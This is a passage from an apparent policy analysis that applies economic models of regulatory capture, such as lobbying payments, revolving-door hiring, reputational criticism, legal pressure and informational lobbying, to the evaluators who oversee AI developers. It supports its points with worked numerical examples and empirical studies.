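The size of the payments is a poor guide to the harm from lobbying. Suppose *g* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. A developer lobbying alone moves the decision down by 0.25 and needs to pay the evaluator only 0.0625. Suppose a campaign group with the same weight then starts lobbying for *t* + 0.5. The two pressures cancel, and the evaluator sets *y* = *t*, as it would without lobbying. But each side has to pay 0.125 to stop the evaluator from siding with the other. The evaluator collects 0.25 in total, four times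 as much as before, even though it makes the decision the regulator wanted.

### Changing the delegation in response

A neutral evaluator under this kind of lobbying behaves just like an unlobbied evaluator with a bias of −*sg*/(1 + *s*). The regulator can therefore apply the earlier results about lenient evaluators and set a floor on strictness. In the next table, *g* is 0.5.

| Weight of the developer's interest (*s*) | Shift in the decision | Regulator's loss: full delegation | Regulator's loss: best floor |
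|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | −0.17 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 1.37 | −0.29 | 0.083 | 0.051 |
| 3 | −0.38 | 0.141 | 0.070 |

When *s* exceeds about 1.37, full delegation is worse for the regulator than deciding uninformed, which gives a loss of 0.083. Delegating with a floor is still better than either, though its advantage shrinks as *s* grows. If *g* is below 0.289, even an extremely influential developer can't make full delegation worse than deciding uninformed, because the developer never wants to move the decision far enough.

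The regulator could instead choose an evaluator whose caution offsets the lobbying. If the evaluator's bias *b* equals *sg*, the decision is exactly *t*. With *g* = 0.3 and *s* = 1, the required bias is 0.3, far more than the bias of about 0.045 that could be worth accepting to make an evaluator work harder. This solution is fragile because the regulator gets the right conditions only while the developer keeps paying the evaluator to be less strict than the evaluator would like. If the payments stop, the evaluator is too strict by 0.3, and the regulator loses 0.090 under full delegation, more than if it had decided alone.

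In *Lobbying bureaucrats*, Bennedsen and Feldmann (2006) extend the standard model of delegation to include an interest group that lobbies the bureaucracy while it carries out policy, and study how the legislature should respond to this lobbying. They find that the best amount of delegation and the group's influence both depend on whether control of government is unified or divided.

The running example, with *g* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5, suggests why control could matter. If the legislature and the executive agree, they can appoint a neutral evaluator, and lobbying then raises the legislature's loss from zero to 0.010. If a more cautious executive instead appoints an evaluator with *b* = 0.3, the legislature would rather decide uninformed than delegate fully without lobbying. Lobbying reduces the evaluator's effective bias to 0.1, which makes full delegation worthwhile. Lobbying can therefore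 make a legislature more willing to delegate by moving an unfriendly agency closer to the legislature's position. Legislatures do tend to delegate less under divided government, according to the research that Groll and O'Halloran review, but conflict between the parties could explain this without any lobbying.

### Why a job can work better than a bribe

Both models of payment assume that the developer keeps its word. An evaluator that has hidden a finding can't sue for its reward, so it needs some other reason to expect payment. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that a job solves this problem better than a bribe because a job is visible to other people.

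In their model, a long-lived firm faces a series of experts, each of whom works for the agency for one period and may be able to hide evidence that the firm's product is unsafe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI system in five is unsafe, that hiding the evidence is worth 100 to the developer, and that the developer promises the evaluator a job that pays 40 more than the evaluator's work is worth. Once the evaluator has kept quiet and left the agency, the developer could save 40 by breaking its promise. But later evaluators would notice and stop keeping quiet, so the developer would lose the net gain of 60 on each unsafe system, or 12 per system on average. It therefore keeps its promise if it values each future evaluation at least 77% as much as the one before. A developer whose systems are evaluated every month will easily meet this threshold, but one with a single product to release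 will not.

Later evaluators never learn whether the developer paid a bribe, because publicising it would risk an investigation that might overturn the verdict. The developer can, however, hire an evaluator openly and plausibly say it wanted the evaluator's expertise. Later evaluators can see which of their predecessors the developer hired, so nobody has to propose a deal. Protecting whistleblowers then does little good, because there is no conversation to report.

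The same reasoning casts some doubt on disclosure as a remedy. ProMarket reports that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required disclosure of the names of credit-rating analysts who left to work for firms they had covered. Disclosure helps outsiders recheck an analyst's old ratings, but if nobody does, it may mainly show the remaining analysts which firms reward favorable ratings with jobs.

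### Banning some moves instead of all of them

A regulator could ban evaluators from ever working for the developers they evaluate. This would remove the reward for leniency, but it would also keep useful expertise out of the industry, and evaluators would demand higher pay to make up for the lost job prospects. De Chiara and Schwarz therefore propose a conditional ban, which lets an expert join the firm later only if the expert reported evidence against it. Some rules on the later employment of American procurement officials already depend on what the official did in office.

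The regulator can instead outbid the developer by rewarding evaluators for reporting evidence. In the example above, a developer that values each future evaluation 77% as much as the one before can credibly promise a job premium of up to 40. At 99%, it can promise up to 95. The reward has to match this premium, so its average cost rises from 8 to 19 per system. The conditional ban costs the same however patient the developer is, so it seems best where the same developer and agency deal with each other often. Where they meet only once, the developer's promise isn't credible, and the regulator can let evaluators take jobs with the developer.

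The conditional ban's advantage over a blanket one depends on how often evaluators find something. If only one system in five is unsafe, four evaluators in five have nothing to report and lose the right to take an industry job under the conditional ban, even though they did their work honestly. Suppose that right is worth 10 to each evaluator. The regulator must then raise pay by 10 under a blanket ban and by 8 under a conditional one, which is a modest saving.

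The condition works well when finding evidence takes effort, because an evaluator that wants an industry job then has to look hard for problems. But an evaluator that can exaggerate a minor problem will be tempted to do that instead. The basic model rules this out by assuming that experts can't fabricate evidence. The condition can also weaken the developer's incentives. De Chiara and Schwarz find that a firm that can affect its product's safety may invest too little in it, because the firm can hire an expert only after the expert has found a fault.

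Their model supports similar conditions on temporary bans, or cooling-off periods. If an evaluator reports several times, the rule should depend mainly on its early reports. If it depended on late reports, a developer could safely buy the early ones. Under a rule based on early reports, the developer has a reason to buy later ones only if the early ones went badly. The regulator also needs to watch bribes and job offers together, because blocking one can lead the developer to use the other. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest this is one reason why bribery is common in poorer countries with weak monitoring, and the revolving door in richer ones.

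### Whether employers want lenient evaluators or good ones

All this assumes that the developer hires evaluators to reward leniency, but it may instead want people who understand evaluation. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has reason to become skilled and to show it, perhaps by being tough. Yeon-Koo Che made this argument in 1995. In his model, a regulator can also gain by tolerating some collusion, because the prospect of collusion makes the evaluator monitor more closely.

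Credit-rating analysts offer a good test of whether job prospects bias evaluators, since other agencies often rate the same securities or firms. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who later joined a firm they rated, and compared their ratings of that firm with other agencies' ratings of it. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but showed no sign of inflating other firms' ratings. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, found that investment banks more often hired accurate analysts, and that analysts became more accurate as their chance of a bank job rose.

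These findings are compatible, because an analyst can build a reputation for accuracy across many ratings and still be generous to the one firm that is about to hire them. De Chiara and Schwarz note some evidence of this from Kempf herself, who found that analysts who were unusually optimistic about a deal were more likely to join one of the banks behind it. A regulator who checks only an evaluator's average accuracy could therefore miss generous ratings for a future employer.

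Evidence from other fields is just as mixed. American patent examiners grant more patents to the law firms that later hire them, and other inventors cite those patents less, which suggests a lower standard. The gap is smaller when firms are hiring less for unrelated reasons, such as a recession. By contrast, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had a somewhat tougher record if they later joined law firms, though those who later worked in Washington were laxer. In Brazil, health officials who later joined private suppliers had bought at lower prices while in government.

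Most of these studies examine the revolving door by looking at which officials eventually took industry jobs. That makes cause and effect hard to separate, because a naturally lenient official may attract job offers without having acted in the hope of one.

### Evidence from federal pay records

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses a salary threshold in American law to study officials while they are still in government. For a year after leaving, senior federal employees may not contact their old agency on someone else's behalf or advise foreign entities. Employees count as senior once their base salary reaches the threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Those who hope to lobby their agency after leaving therefore have a reason to earn slightly less than that.

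The study uses about 22 million annual pay records from 2004 to 2021. For each of 166 agencies, it estimates how salaries would have been distributed without the threshold, allowing for the usual crowding at the top of pay grades. It then checks whether more people than estimated earn just below the threshold and fewer earn just above it.

The excess was statistically significant in 33 agencies. There, about 49% of the employees who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold stayed below it, and the marginal employee was willing to give up about $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary. When Kalmenovitz and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed a significant excess.

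The 49% applies only to employees whose pay was near the threshold. Only 4.3% of the trackable employees in these agencies ever earned a salary in the $5,000 below it. Kalmenovitz and colleagues had put the figures at 31% and $11,000 in a draft three months earlier, so the existence of the effect is better established than its size. Xiao (2025) lists the study as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*.

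The SEC provides the best evidence that the threshold itself causes the crowding. Its staff were exempt from the restriction until 2014, and their salaries began to crowd below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Congressional staff seem to respond the same way. A 2007 law placed a similar restriction on those earning at least 75% of a member's salary, and Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff kept their pay below that level.

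#### Whether the hope of a job made officials lenient

Keeping a job option open does no harm by itself, so Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested whether it affected decisions. They compared 609 SEC enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold. Before 2014, lawyers above and below the threshold brought similar numbers of cases. Afterwards, those above it, who now faced the restriction, brought more cases than those below, including more alleging fraud and more that the defendants contested. This is what one would expect if the hope of an outside job had been making lawyers lenient.

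The result could also reflect which lawyers stayed above the threshold. The share of these lawyers below it rose from 64% to 94% after the change. The few who stayed above it probably cared least about leaving, and they may have been more committed to enforcement all along. The comparison accounts for office, year and length of service, but it can't fully separate the effect of the restriction from the kind of lawyer who accepted it.

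The 33 agencies also had about 15% fewer paperwork regulations than the others. This is weaker evidence, because the two groups differ in other ways too. Many of the 33 regulate finance, and as a group they are more independent and attract more lobbying.

Studies of agency heads point in the opposite direction. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) traced the careers of the people who ran 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads who had moved between government and the private sector than under other heads. They also issued more new regulation but did not deregulate more. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), a later paper from the same project, reports the same pattern.

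The SEC test examines how people already in post respond when the value of a future job changes, while the study of agency heads compares people with different careers, who may also differ in ability and ambition. A stricter head also isn't necessarily a better one. Duchin and Wang found that revolving-door heads were 45% to 60% more likely than other heads to oversee rules of above-median complexity, depending on the measure. A former official who understands complicated rules is worth more to a firm that has to follow them, so career stakes could lead an evaluator to write conditions that are stricter and harder to follow than the regulator would want.

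#### What a longer ban would achieve

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their estimates to simulate other policies. Extending the one-year restriction to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13%. Abolishing the restriction would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. The effects are small partly because employees can avoid the restriction by keeping their pay below the threshold. Doubling the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials would cut leniency by half, but it would also reduce the supply of staff by 4.1%. These simulations are based on the assumption that leniency improves an official's prospects, and the evidence on that is divided.

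A single rule for every evaluator would be hard to justify. Former government employees hold 7.7% of the directorships and executive posts in America's largest listed companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the effects of such moves depend on which agency they left, how senior they were there and how much time passed before they joined the company. De Chiara and Schwarz likewise doubt that one cooling-off period could suit many agencies, and show that a badly timed one can leave the firm, the evaluator and the principal all worse off.

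## Lobbying with criticism and pressure

A developer can influence an evaluator by calling its decisions incompetent in the press, contesting them in court, or filing so many objections that defending a strict rule becomes a burden. Most of this is legal, and none of it requires a secret deal or offering the evaluator anything, so bans on gifts and later jobs do not prevent it.

### Criticising only the strict decisions

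Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models an official who wants to make good decisions but also to appear competent. The economist George Hilton coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972 for regulators who pacify firms in the hope of a job in the industry. Leaver's official has a reason to pacify the firm even without that hope, because the official cares about the opinion of peers or future employers outside the industry, and the firm influences which of the official's mistakes they hear about.

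This example applies the model to AI with invented numbers. Half of all systems are dangerous and need strict conditions, and the rest are safe and need lenient ones. Half of all evaluators are able and run tests that are right 90% of the time, while the rest are weaker and run tests that are right 60% of the time. Each evaluator knows which kind it is, but outsiders do not. The developer knows whether its system is dangerous, can prove it, and prefers lenient conditions either way.

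Before the evaluator decides, the developer makes clear that it will publicise any strict decision that was a mistake and otherwise stay silent. Outsiders can then infer that a strict decision was right if the developer stays silent, but they learn nothing if the evaluator is lenient.

Suppose outsiders expect every evaluator to follow its tests. They then put the chance that an evaluator is able at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% after a correct strict decision, and at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20% after an exposed mistake. The chance stays at 50% after a lenient decision.

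A weaker evaluator whose tests indicate danger can therefore expect a reputation of

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44

if it is strict, and 0.50 if it is lenient. Being strict is still more likely to be right, by 60% to 40%. Let *W* be the satisfaction of making the right decision, and δ the weight the evaluator puts on its reputation. Being strict gains it 0.2*W* and costs it 0.06δ, so it is tempted to be lenient once δ is more than about 3.3 times *W*. An able evaluator has no such temptation. Its expected reputation after a strict decision is 0.56, so it welcomes the scrutiny.

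The table shows what a weaker evaluator can expect if outsiders hear about other kinds of mistake.

| Mistakes that outsiders hear about | Tests indicate danger: reputation if strict / lenient | Tests indicate safety: reputation if strict / lenient | Effect on a weaker evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | None |
| Only wrongly strict decisions | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.36 / 0.50 | Too lenient |
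| Only wrongly lenient decisions | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.44 | Too strict |
| Both | 0.44 / 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.44 | None |

The bias comes from one-sided publicity. A campaign group that exposed only wrongly lenient decisions would push weaker evaluators towards strictness. When outsiders hear about both kinds of mistake, following its tests is also best for a weaker evaluator's reputation. The adviser in Lukyanov and colleagues' paper also faced a record of only one kind of mistake, but here the interested party chooses which kind.

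Once δ passes 3.3*W*, weaker evaluators in equilibrium follow a "dangerous" result some of the time and ignore it the rest. They do not all become lenient, because every strict decision would then prove that the evaluator was able, and weaker evaluators would start making strict decisions to benefit from that. With δ at 10*W*, they follow a "dangerous" result about 91% of the time, and they follow it at least 87% of the time however much they care about reputation. At that minimum, their decisions are right 58.7% of the time instead of 60%. In this example, criticism makes decisions only slightly worse, though all the extra mistakes favour the developer. If able evaluators were right 99% of the time, weaker ones might follow a "dangerous" result as little as 70% of the time.

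In the model, the developer loses nothing by carrying out its threat to publicize the evaluator's mistakes. If it did, it might not bother to expose a mistake after the decision, and it would need a reputation for carrying out its threats. The developer must also be able to prove that the evaluator was wrong, because outsiders expect it to complain about strict conditions whether or not the conditions are justified. Leaver expects the bias to shrink as a larger number of informed groups take an interest, because some of them will expose mistakes that the developer would rather not mention.

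### Evidence from American utility commissions

Leaver tested the model on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. A commission sets the revenue that a utility may earn. When a utility's costs fall, the commission can be strict and start a formal review to lower its prices, or be lenient and do nothing. A review reveals the utility's costs, so outsiders can judge whether the review was justified, but few people notice when the commission does not start one.

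Leaver used the length of commissioners' terms to measure how much they care about reputation. A commissioner enjoys having decided well for the rest of the term, and benefits from a good reputation for ever after. With a yearly discount rate *i* and a term of *T* years, the weight on reputation is

δ = 1/[(1 + *i*)^(*T*+1) − 1].

At a discount rate of 5%, δ is 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.9 for a five-year term. If *W* is 1 in the example above, the extra year is enough to make weaker evaluators follow their tests. Longer terms should therefore lead to more reviews, especially when costs are falling.

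The rival hypothesis is capture by bribery, in which the firm pays the official for leniency. Here everybody knows the official's ability, but only the official knows how much they care about deciding well. Longer terms should then lead to *fewer* reviews, because they make bribery easier. The two sides have time to build trust, and each can use past collusion to blackmail the other into more.

The data cover 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five of the states changed their commissioners' terms in those years, and their average term fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. Pennsylvania made the largest cut, from ten years to five. The share of utilities facing a new review in these states fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In the 24 states that kept long terms, it fell from 57% to 25%. The fall was 26 percentage points larger in the states that changed their terms, but because there were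 so few of them, the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

Leaver's main estimates use all 39 states and control for each utility's costs and recent reviews, the commission's other rules, and the state's economy and politics. Going from a five-year to a six-year term raises the yearly chance of a review by 6.3 percentage points on average. The increase is 12.4 points where a utility's costs had fallen fastest, and zero where they had risen fastest. The squawk model predicts this pattern, while bribery would produce the opposite. However, the difference between falling and rising costs is not significant in the simplest estimates that use only changes within each utility over time.

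Each extra year in a term was also associated with residential prices 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The records do not consistently show whether the commission or the utility asked for a review, but if utilities seeking higher prices had caused the extra reviews, longer terms should have been associated with higher prices.

Leaver converts the price difference into a saving of about $20.50 per household per year. The calculation is based on a household using 105 million BTU of electricity (about 30,800 kilowatt-hours), which looks more like its use of all fuels together. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours would have saved about $6.70.

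These effect sizes come from the working paper. The published article, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2009), also finds that longer terms go with more reviews and lower bills. Its before-and-after review rates, which the Cicero Institute repeats in its commentary on the article, *Squawking & Capture*, match those in the working paper.

#### Other explanations

Commissioners with longer terms may simply be more experienced and find it easier to start a review. But when Leaver allowed for how many utilities a commission had reviewed the year before, a rough measure of experience, the difference between falling and rising costs became larger. She also looked at 11 states that shortened their terms between 1976 and 1988. The review rate dropped by about 20 percentage points at the time of the cut, not gradually, even though a shorter term does not immediately make anyone less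 experienced. A better test would follow individual commissioners and compare those with equal experience but different amounts of time left in office.

In a commentary, the Cicero Institute, a think tank, objects that capture involves more than bribes. Large utilities can sue, lobby and complain more than small ones, and a regulated firm may itself be the employer that a commissioner wants to impress. In that case, squawk and capture are hard to tell apart. The institute suggests testing whether shorter terms protected large utilities more than small ones, which Leaver did not test.

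Her evidence also comes from a setting where, as she notes, the law had largely stopped commissioners from moving to the firms they regulated, so it is a weak guide to cases where evaluators can still take such jobs. She concedes that even in the commissions, officials may have been open to bribes, but that firms found criticism more effective.

### Longer terms or shorter ones

Leaver's results support longer terms and fewer appointments of mid-career professionals, who care a good deal about their peers and their next job. She suggests that it may be useful to appoint older career civil servants. The usual advice for preventing capture is the opposite, to set short fixed terms and restrict later employment. After the 2005 scandals at Italy's central bank, for example, the government proposed limiting the governor's term to five years. Leaver warns that this might make the central bank more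 lenient towards the banks it supervises, because the governor would have more reason to avoid their criticism.

Both pieces of advice can be right, for different evaluators. An official whom outsiders can criticise but cannot pay or hire should have a long term, while one who can quietly trade favours with the developer should have a shorter one. Leaver does not recommend permanent appointments, because beyond some term length the danger of collusion may outweigh the benefit of weaker career stakes.

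A regulator facing both dangers can keep the term length the same and change what outsiders hear. Leaver suggests independent public audits that report good decisions as well as mistakes, and support for groups whose interests oppose the firm's. Either measure would move the evaluator from the second row of the table above towards the last.

### Pressure that weakens the rule

In Leaver's model, criticism affects only the evaluator's reputation. Developers can also challenge the rule itself by submitting critical analyses while the evaluator is consulting on it, lobbying other officials, or suing. Groll and O'Halloran model this in the rule-making stage of their game, where the industry group corresponds to the developer here.

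Let *x* be how strict the conditions are in practice. The developer wants *x* to be 0, the regulator wants 1 and the evaluator wants *a*. The evaluator proposes conditions of strictness *z*. The developer then puts effort *e* into pressure, which reduces the strictness to *x* = *z* − *e* but lowers the developer's own payoff by α*e*². A low α means that the developer can apply pressure with little burden to itself. Each unit of effort also lowers the evaluator's payoff by β, through lost time, legal trouble or embarrassment.

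The developer chooses *e* to minimise (*z* − *e*)² + α*e*², which gives

*e* = *z*/(1 + α).

The strictness that remains is *x* = α*z*/(1 + α), so the effort needed to resist a proposal that ends at *x* is *e* = *x*/α. The evaluator knows this when it writes the proposal. It therefore minimises (*x* − *a*)² + β*x*/α, and the result is

*x* = *a* − β/(2α).

When α = 1 and β = 0.4, an evaluator that wants a strictness of 1, as the regulator does, proposes 1.6. The developer halves this, so the final strictness is 0.8. An evaluator that wants 1.2 proposes 2, which the developer halves to 1, the strictness the regulator wants. The regulator should therefore prefer an evaluator stricter than itself, contrary to the ally principle.

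If β were zero, an evaluator that wanted 1 would also propose 2, let the developer bargain it down, and end up with 1. Pressure changes the outcome only because the evaluator dislikes being under it. A regulator that pays the evaluator's legal costs and defends it in public lowers β, and so gets stricter conditions from the same evaluator.

#### Capture without visible lobbying

The next table keeps β at 0.4 and the evaluator's wish at 1, and makes pressure steadily cheaper for the developer.

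| Cost of pressure to the developer (α) | Evaluator's proposal | Developer's effort | Final strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As pressure becomes cheaper, the developer at first uses more of it. After a point it uses less, because the evaluator concedes so much that they have little left to dispute. When β is at least 2α*a*, as in the last row, the evaluator proposes what the developer wants from the start, and the developer does nothing. Groll and O'Halloran offer this as a definition of capture, in which the threat of lobbying alone is enough.

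An outsider counting lawsuits and hostile submissions would see the same amount of pressure in the first and fourth rows, although the conditions are four times as strict in the first. In the last row, they would see a quiet, cooperative relationship. A lack of conflict could mean that the evaluator is captured, that the developer has no influence worth using, or that the two agree. To tell which, the regulator has to compare the conditions with independent evidence of the system's risks.

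#### How much discretion to leave

The regulator can also limit the evaluator's discretion. In the model, circumstances that only the evaluator and the developer can see make any given rule turn out stricter or more lenient by up to *R*, with every value equally likely. A regulator that takes no contributions itself should choose as a default the rule that would be right on average, and let the final rule differ from it by up to

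*d* = *R* − |*a* − 1 − β/(2α)|.

With *R* = 0.5, α = 1 and β = 0.4, an evaluator that wants 1 should get discretion of 0.3 in either direction. The regulator's average loss is then 0.029, the same as with an unpressured evaluator that has a bias of 0.2 and the best cap. An evaluator that wants 1.2 should get the full 0.5, and the loss is then zero. One that wants only 0.8 is already too lenient, and pressure makes it more lenient, so its discretion should fall to 0.1. The limits help because they apply to the final rule, so the developer cannot push it below the lowest permitted strictness.

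If the principal is a legislature that values contributions, the group can also influence the default. A legislature that gives policy 70% of the weight and contributions 30% would lower the default from 1 to 0.7.

Groll and O'Halloran present these results as hypotheses and do not test them. Some studies they review show that groups keep lobbying after a law has passed and that their lobbying affects the content of agencies' rules. Those studies do not measure β, so they cannot show how much of the effect comes from evaluators' wish to avoid trouble.

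### Threats against the evaluator

A developer may also threaten the evaluator personally. In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) study an official who would always choose good policies if left alone, because good policies win re-election. Once an interest group can harass the official, he or she chooses good policies only in some circumstances. Honest and able leaders may then make bad decisions, so a bad decision does not show that the leader was corrupt or incompetent.

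Their remedies include making harassment harder for the group and making office more valuable to the official. For example, suppose that an evaluator keeps its job only if it decides well, but that deciding well would bring a smear campaign that does it harm worth 8. It will give in if the job is worth 5 and resist if the job is worth 9. A more valuable job strengthens an evaluator only if it keeps the job by deciding well. If its future depends on people who hear only about its strict mistakes, a more valuable career makes it easier to intimidate, which is why Leaver's officials decide worse when their careers matter more to them.

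Dal Bó and Di Tella also argue that the public may do well to choose leaders who are hard to intimidate and to ignore negative reports about an official's private life. Threatening an official with a smear has little force if the public would not act on it.

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) explains why threats and payments work well together. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels offered Colombian judges. The model covers lawsuits and smear campaigns as well as violence. Suppose an evaluator would need a payment of 30 to approve a dangerous system. If the developer can credibly threaten harm that the evaluator values at 20, a payment of 10 is enough. The evaluator is then 20 worse off whether it accepts or refuses, whereas without the threat it could refuse and lose nothing.

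Threats affect who applies for the job. If a post is worth 100, it can attract people who would earn up to 100 elsewhere. If applicants expect threats that make it worth 20 less, those who could earn more than 80 stay away. The developer wants only to change a decision, but its threats also lower the ability of future evaluators. In Leaver's model, the evaluators who give way to criticism are the less able ones, so threats could also make later criticism more effective.

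Dal Bó and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a society might protect officials from prosecution, which would be hard to justify if interest groups only offered bribes. Where courts are weak, groups can threaten officials with false charges, and immunity removes that threat. Immunity has a drawback where courts work well, because it also protects corrupt officials.

A successful threat leaves little evidence, because the person making it rarely has to carry it out. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. Evaluators of AI systems are more likely to face lawsuits than violence, but one ruinous lawsuit could also influence many people whom the developer never sues.

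### When a stricter evaluator backfires

An evaluator that wants 1.2, like one chosen to offset payments, is too strict if the developer stops lobbying. Choosing it over an evaluator that shares the regulator's views brings the decision closer to 1 only if pressure lowers the decision by more than 0.1, half of the 0.2 that the regulator allowed for. A regulator unsure of the pressure should therefore correct for less than the most it thinks possible. It may not need to correct at all if other groups are pushing for strictness or the evaluator already fears blame for an accident.

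The appointment itself can also increase the pressure, because a developer can truthfully tell the press and the courts that the regulator deliberately chose a hostile evaluator. If that doubles the harm that each unit of pressure does to the evaluator, β rises to 0.8 and pressure lowers strictness by 0.4. The final strictness is then 0.8, the same as the regulator would have had from an evaluator that shared its views.

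Where pressure takes the developer very little effort, appointing a slightly stricter evaluator makes no difference. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, an evaluator that wants conditions of strictness 1 and one that wants 1.2 both give the developer everything it asks for. To get conditions of strictness 1, the regulator would need an evaluator that wants 3, and if the developer stopped lobbying, that evaluator would impose conditions three times as strict as the regulator wants. Lowering β is safer because it does no harm if the pressure disappears.

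A decision with only two options, strict or lenient, leaves more room for error. In Leaver's example with *W* = 1 and δ = 5, an extra 0.1 of satisfaction from being strict is enough to make a weaker evaluator follow a "dangerous" result despite the developer's criticism. While the criticism continues, the evaluator will still follow a "safe" result as long as the extra satisfaction is below 0.9. If the criticism stops, that limit falls to 0.2, and an evaluator above it would be strict whatever its tests indicated.

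A single evaluator may also deal with developers that differ greatly in their ability to apply pressure. Suppose that pressure costs a large developer with many lawyers half as much as in the original example (α = 0.5), and a small one twice as much (α = 2). With β at 0.4, the evaluator that wants 1.2 delivers 0.8 for the large developer, which is too lenient, and 1.1 for the small one, which is too strict. A stricter evaluator would be less lenient with the large developer but even harsher on the small one. A minimum set of conditions for every developer would limit what the large one could gain from pressure without making the evaluator stricter with the small one.

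## Lobbying with information

A developer can also lobby by providing information, which can help the regulator because the developer often knows more about its system than anyone else. Reiss (2014) objects to the term "capture" partly because it implies that any close relationship between industry and regulator is bad, even though industry usually has information that nobody else has and more reason to share it with a friendly regulator.

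In the running example, the regulator would lose nothing if the developer truthfully reported *t*. But the developer wants *t* − 0.3, and advice conveys nothing when the two sides' preferences differ by 1/4 or more. The developer's information becomes useful only if someone can check it, or if whoever hears it has views closer to the developer's.

### Proposals that the regulator cannot check

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows how much both sides can lose when checking is rare. In its example, put here in terms of AI, a developer proposes one of eight possible release plans. Compared with no release, each plan is worth *x* to the developer and 2 − *x* to the regulator. On average *x* is 1, so a plan picked at random would benefit both. But the developer's favourite of the eight has an average *x* of 2.7, which leaves the regulator 0.7 worse off than no release.

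Suppose the regulator can check one proposal in four. The risk of a check makes the developer careful enough that 84% of its proposals would benefit both sides. Yet the regulator accepts only 17% of the proposals it can't check, so 34% of all proposals go through. If the regulator were expected to accept more unchecked proposals, the developer would propose its own favourite more often.

Both sides would do better if the developer drew a plan by lot instead of choosing one. The developer's average payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90, and the regulator's from 0.10 to 1.03. Both can also gain when the regulator can check more often, because more of the good proposals then pass. Ali and colleagues suggest that this is why industry groups work hard to educate regulators, even though this makes regulators better at catching them.

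### Handing over to someone who can check

A regulator that can't assess the developer's evidence can delegate to an evaluator that can. *Interest group lobbying and the delegation of policy authority* (Sloof, 2000) models politicians who can delegate to bureaucrats. Only the bureaucrats can assess what an interest group tells them, but they may want a different policy than the politicians do. The politicians delegate if the bureaucrats are not too biased and the group does not have too much at stake. Even so, they sometimes prefer a biased bureaucracy, and sometimes prefer the group to have more at stake. Groll and O'Halloran explain that politicians may prefer bias because it can make lobbying more informative, which may be worth some drift in policy.

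An invented example shows how both preferences can arise. Four in five systems are safe, and the regulator loses 1 for each wrong decision. The developer gains 20 from release and loses 10 by preparing a dossier of evidence. The regulator can't tell a sound dossier from a misleading one. A dossier carries no information, because it would help the developer of a dangerous system as much as the developer of a safe one. The regulator therefore releases every system and loses 0.2 per system on average.

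If the evaluator spots 60% of misleading dossiers, the developer of a dangerous system now has only a 40% chance of release. That chance is worth 8, so the developer does not spend 10 on a dossier. The developer of a safe system would still spend 10 if it had to.

A developer may not have to give a neutral evaluator a dossier. Most systems are safe, so the evaluator will release one without a dossier unless everybody expects it to treat a missing dossier as a sign of danger. An evaluator that counts each wrongful release five times would refuse a system without a dossier. Developers of safe systems then have to prove that their systems are safe, and every decision is right. The bias makes the developer work here, rather than the evaluator as in the earlier examples.

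The result depends on how much release is worth to the developer. If release is worth only 8, nobody prepares a dossier, the strict evaluator refuses every system, and the regulator loses 0.8. If release is worth 40, developers of dangerous systems also prepare dossiers. Two in five of them win approval, and the regulator loses 0.08.

Sloof also finds that interest groups typically lobby politicians to delegate more. An industry's support for an expert regulator is therefore only a weak sign that it expects to control the regulator, because it may instead want one that can understand its evidence.

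#### A strict evaluator or a friendly one

If the evaluator can't check the evidence either, the regulator may need an evaluator whose wishes are closer to the developer's. Suppose the evaluator in the running example has no tests of its own and must rely on the developer's word. A neutral evaluator is 0.3 away from the developer's wishes, so it learns nothing, and the regulator loses 0.083. An evaluator that is too lenient by 0.15 is only 0.15 away, which is close enough for the developer to convey "low" or "high". The regulator's loss falls to 0.066, about a third of which comes from the evaluator's leniency.

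Groll and O'Halloran describe recent work by Sean Gailmard and John Patty that reaches a similar conclusion. Agencies become partly captured without anyone buying them, because an agency needs preferences closer to an industry's to get information from it. A regulator therefore needs to know whether a candidate evaluator can verify developers' claims before deciding which bias the evaluator should have.

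### What the choice of venue reveals

A lobbyist also reveals information by choosing whom to lobby. *Whose Ear (or Arm) to Bend?* (Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty, 2005) models an interest group that can take a problem to a legislature or an agency. The group and the agency know what the problem is. The legislature can find out only by holding hearings, which lower its payoff by 2.

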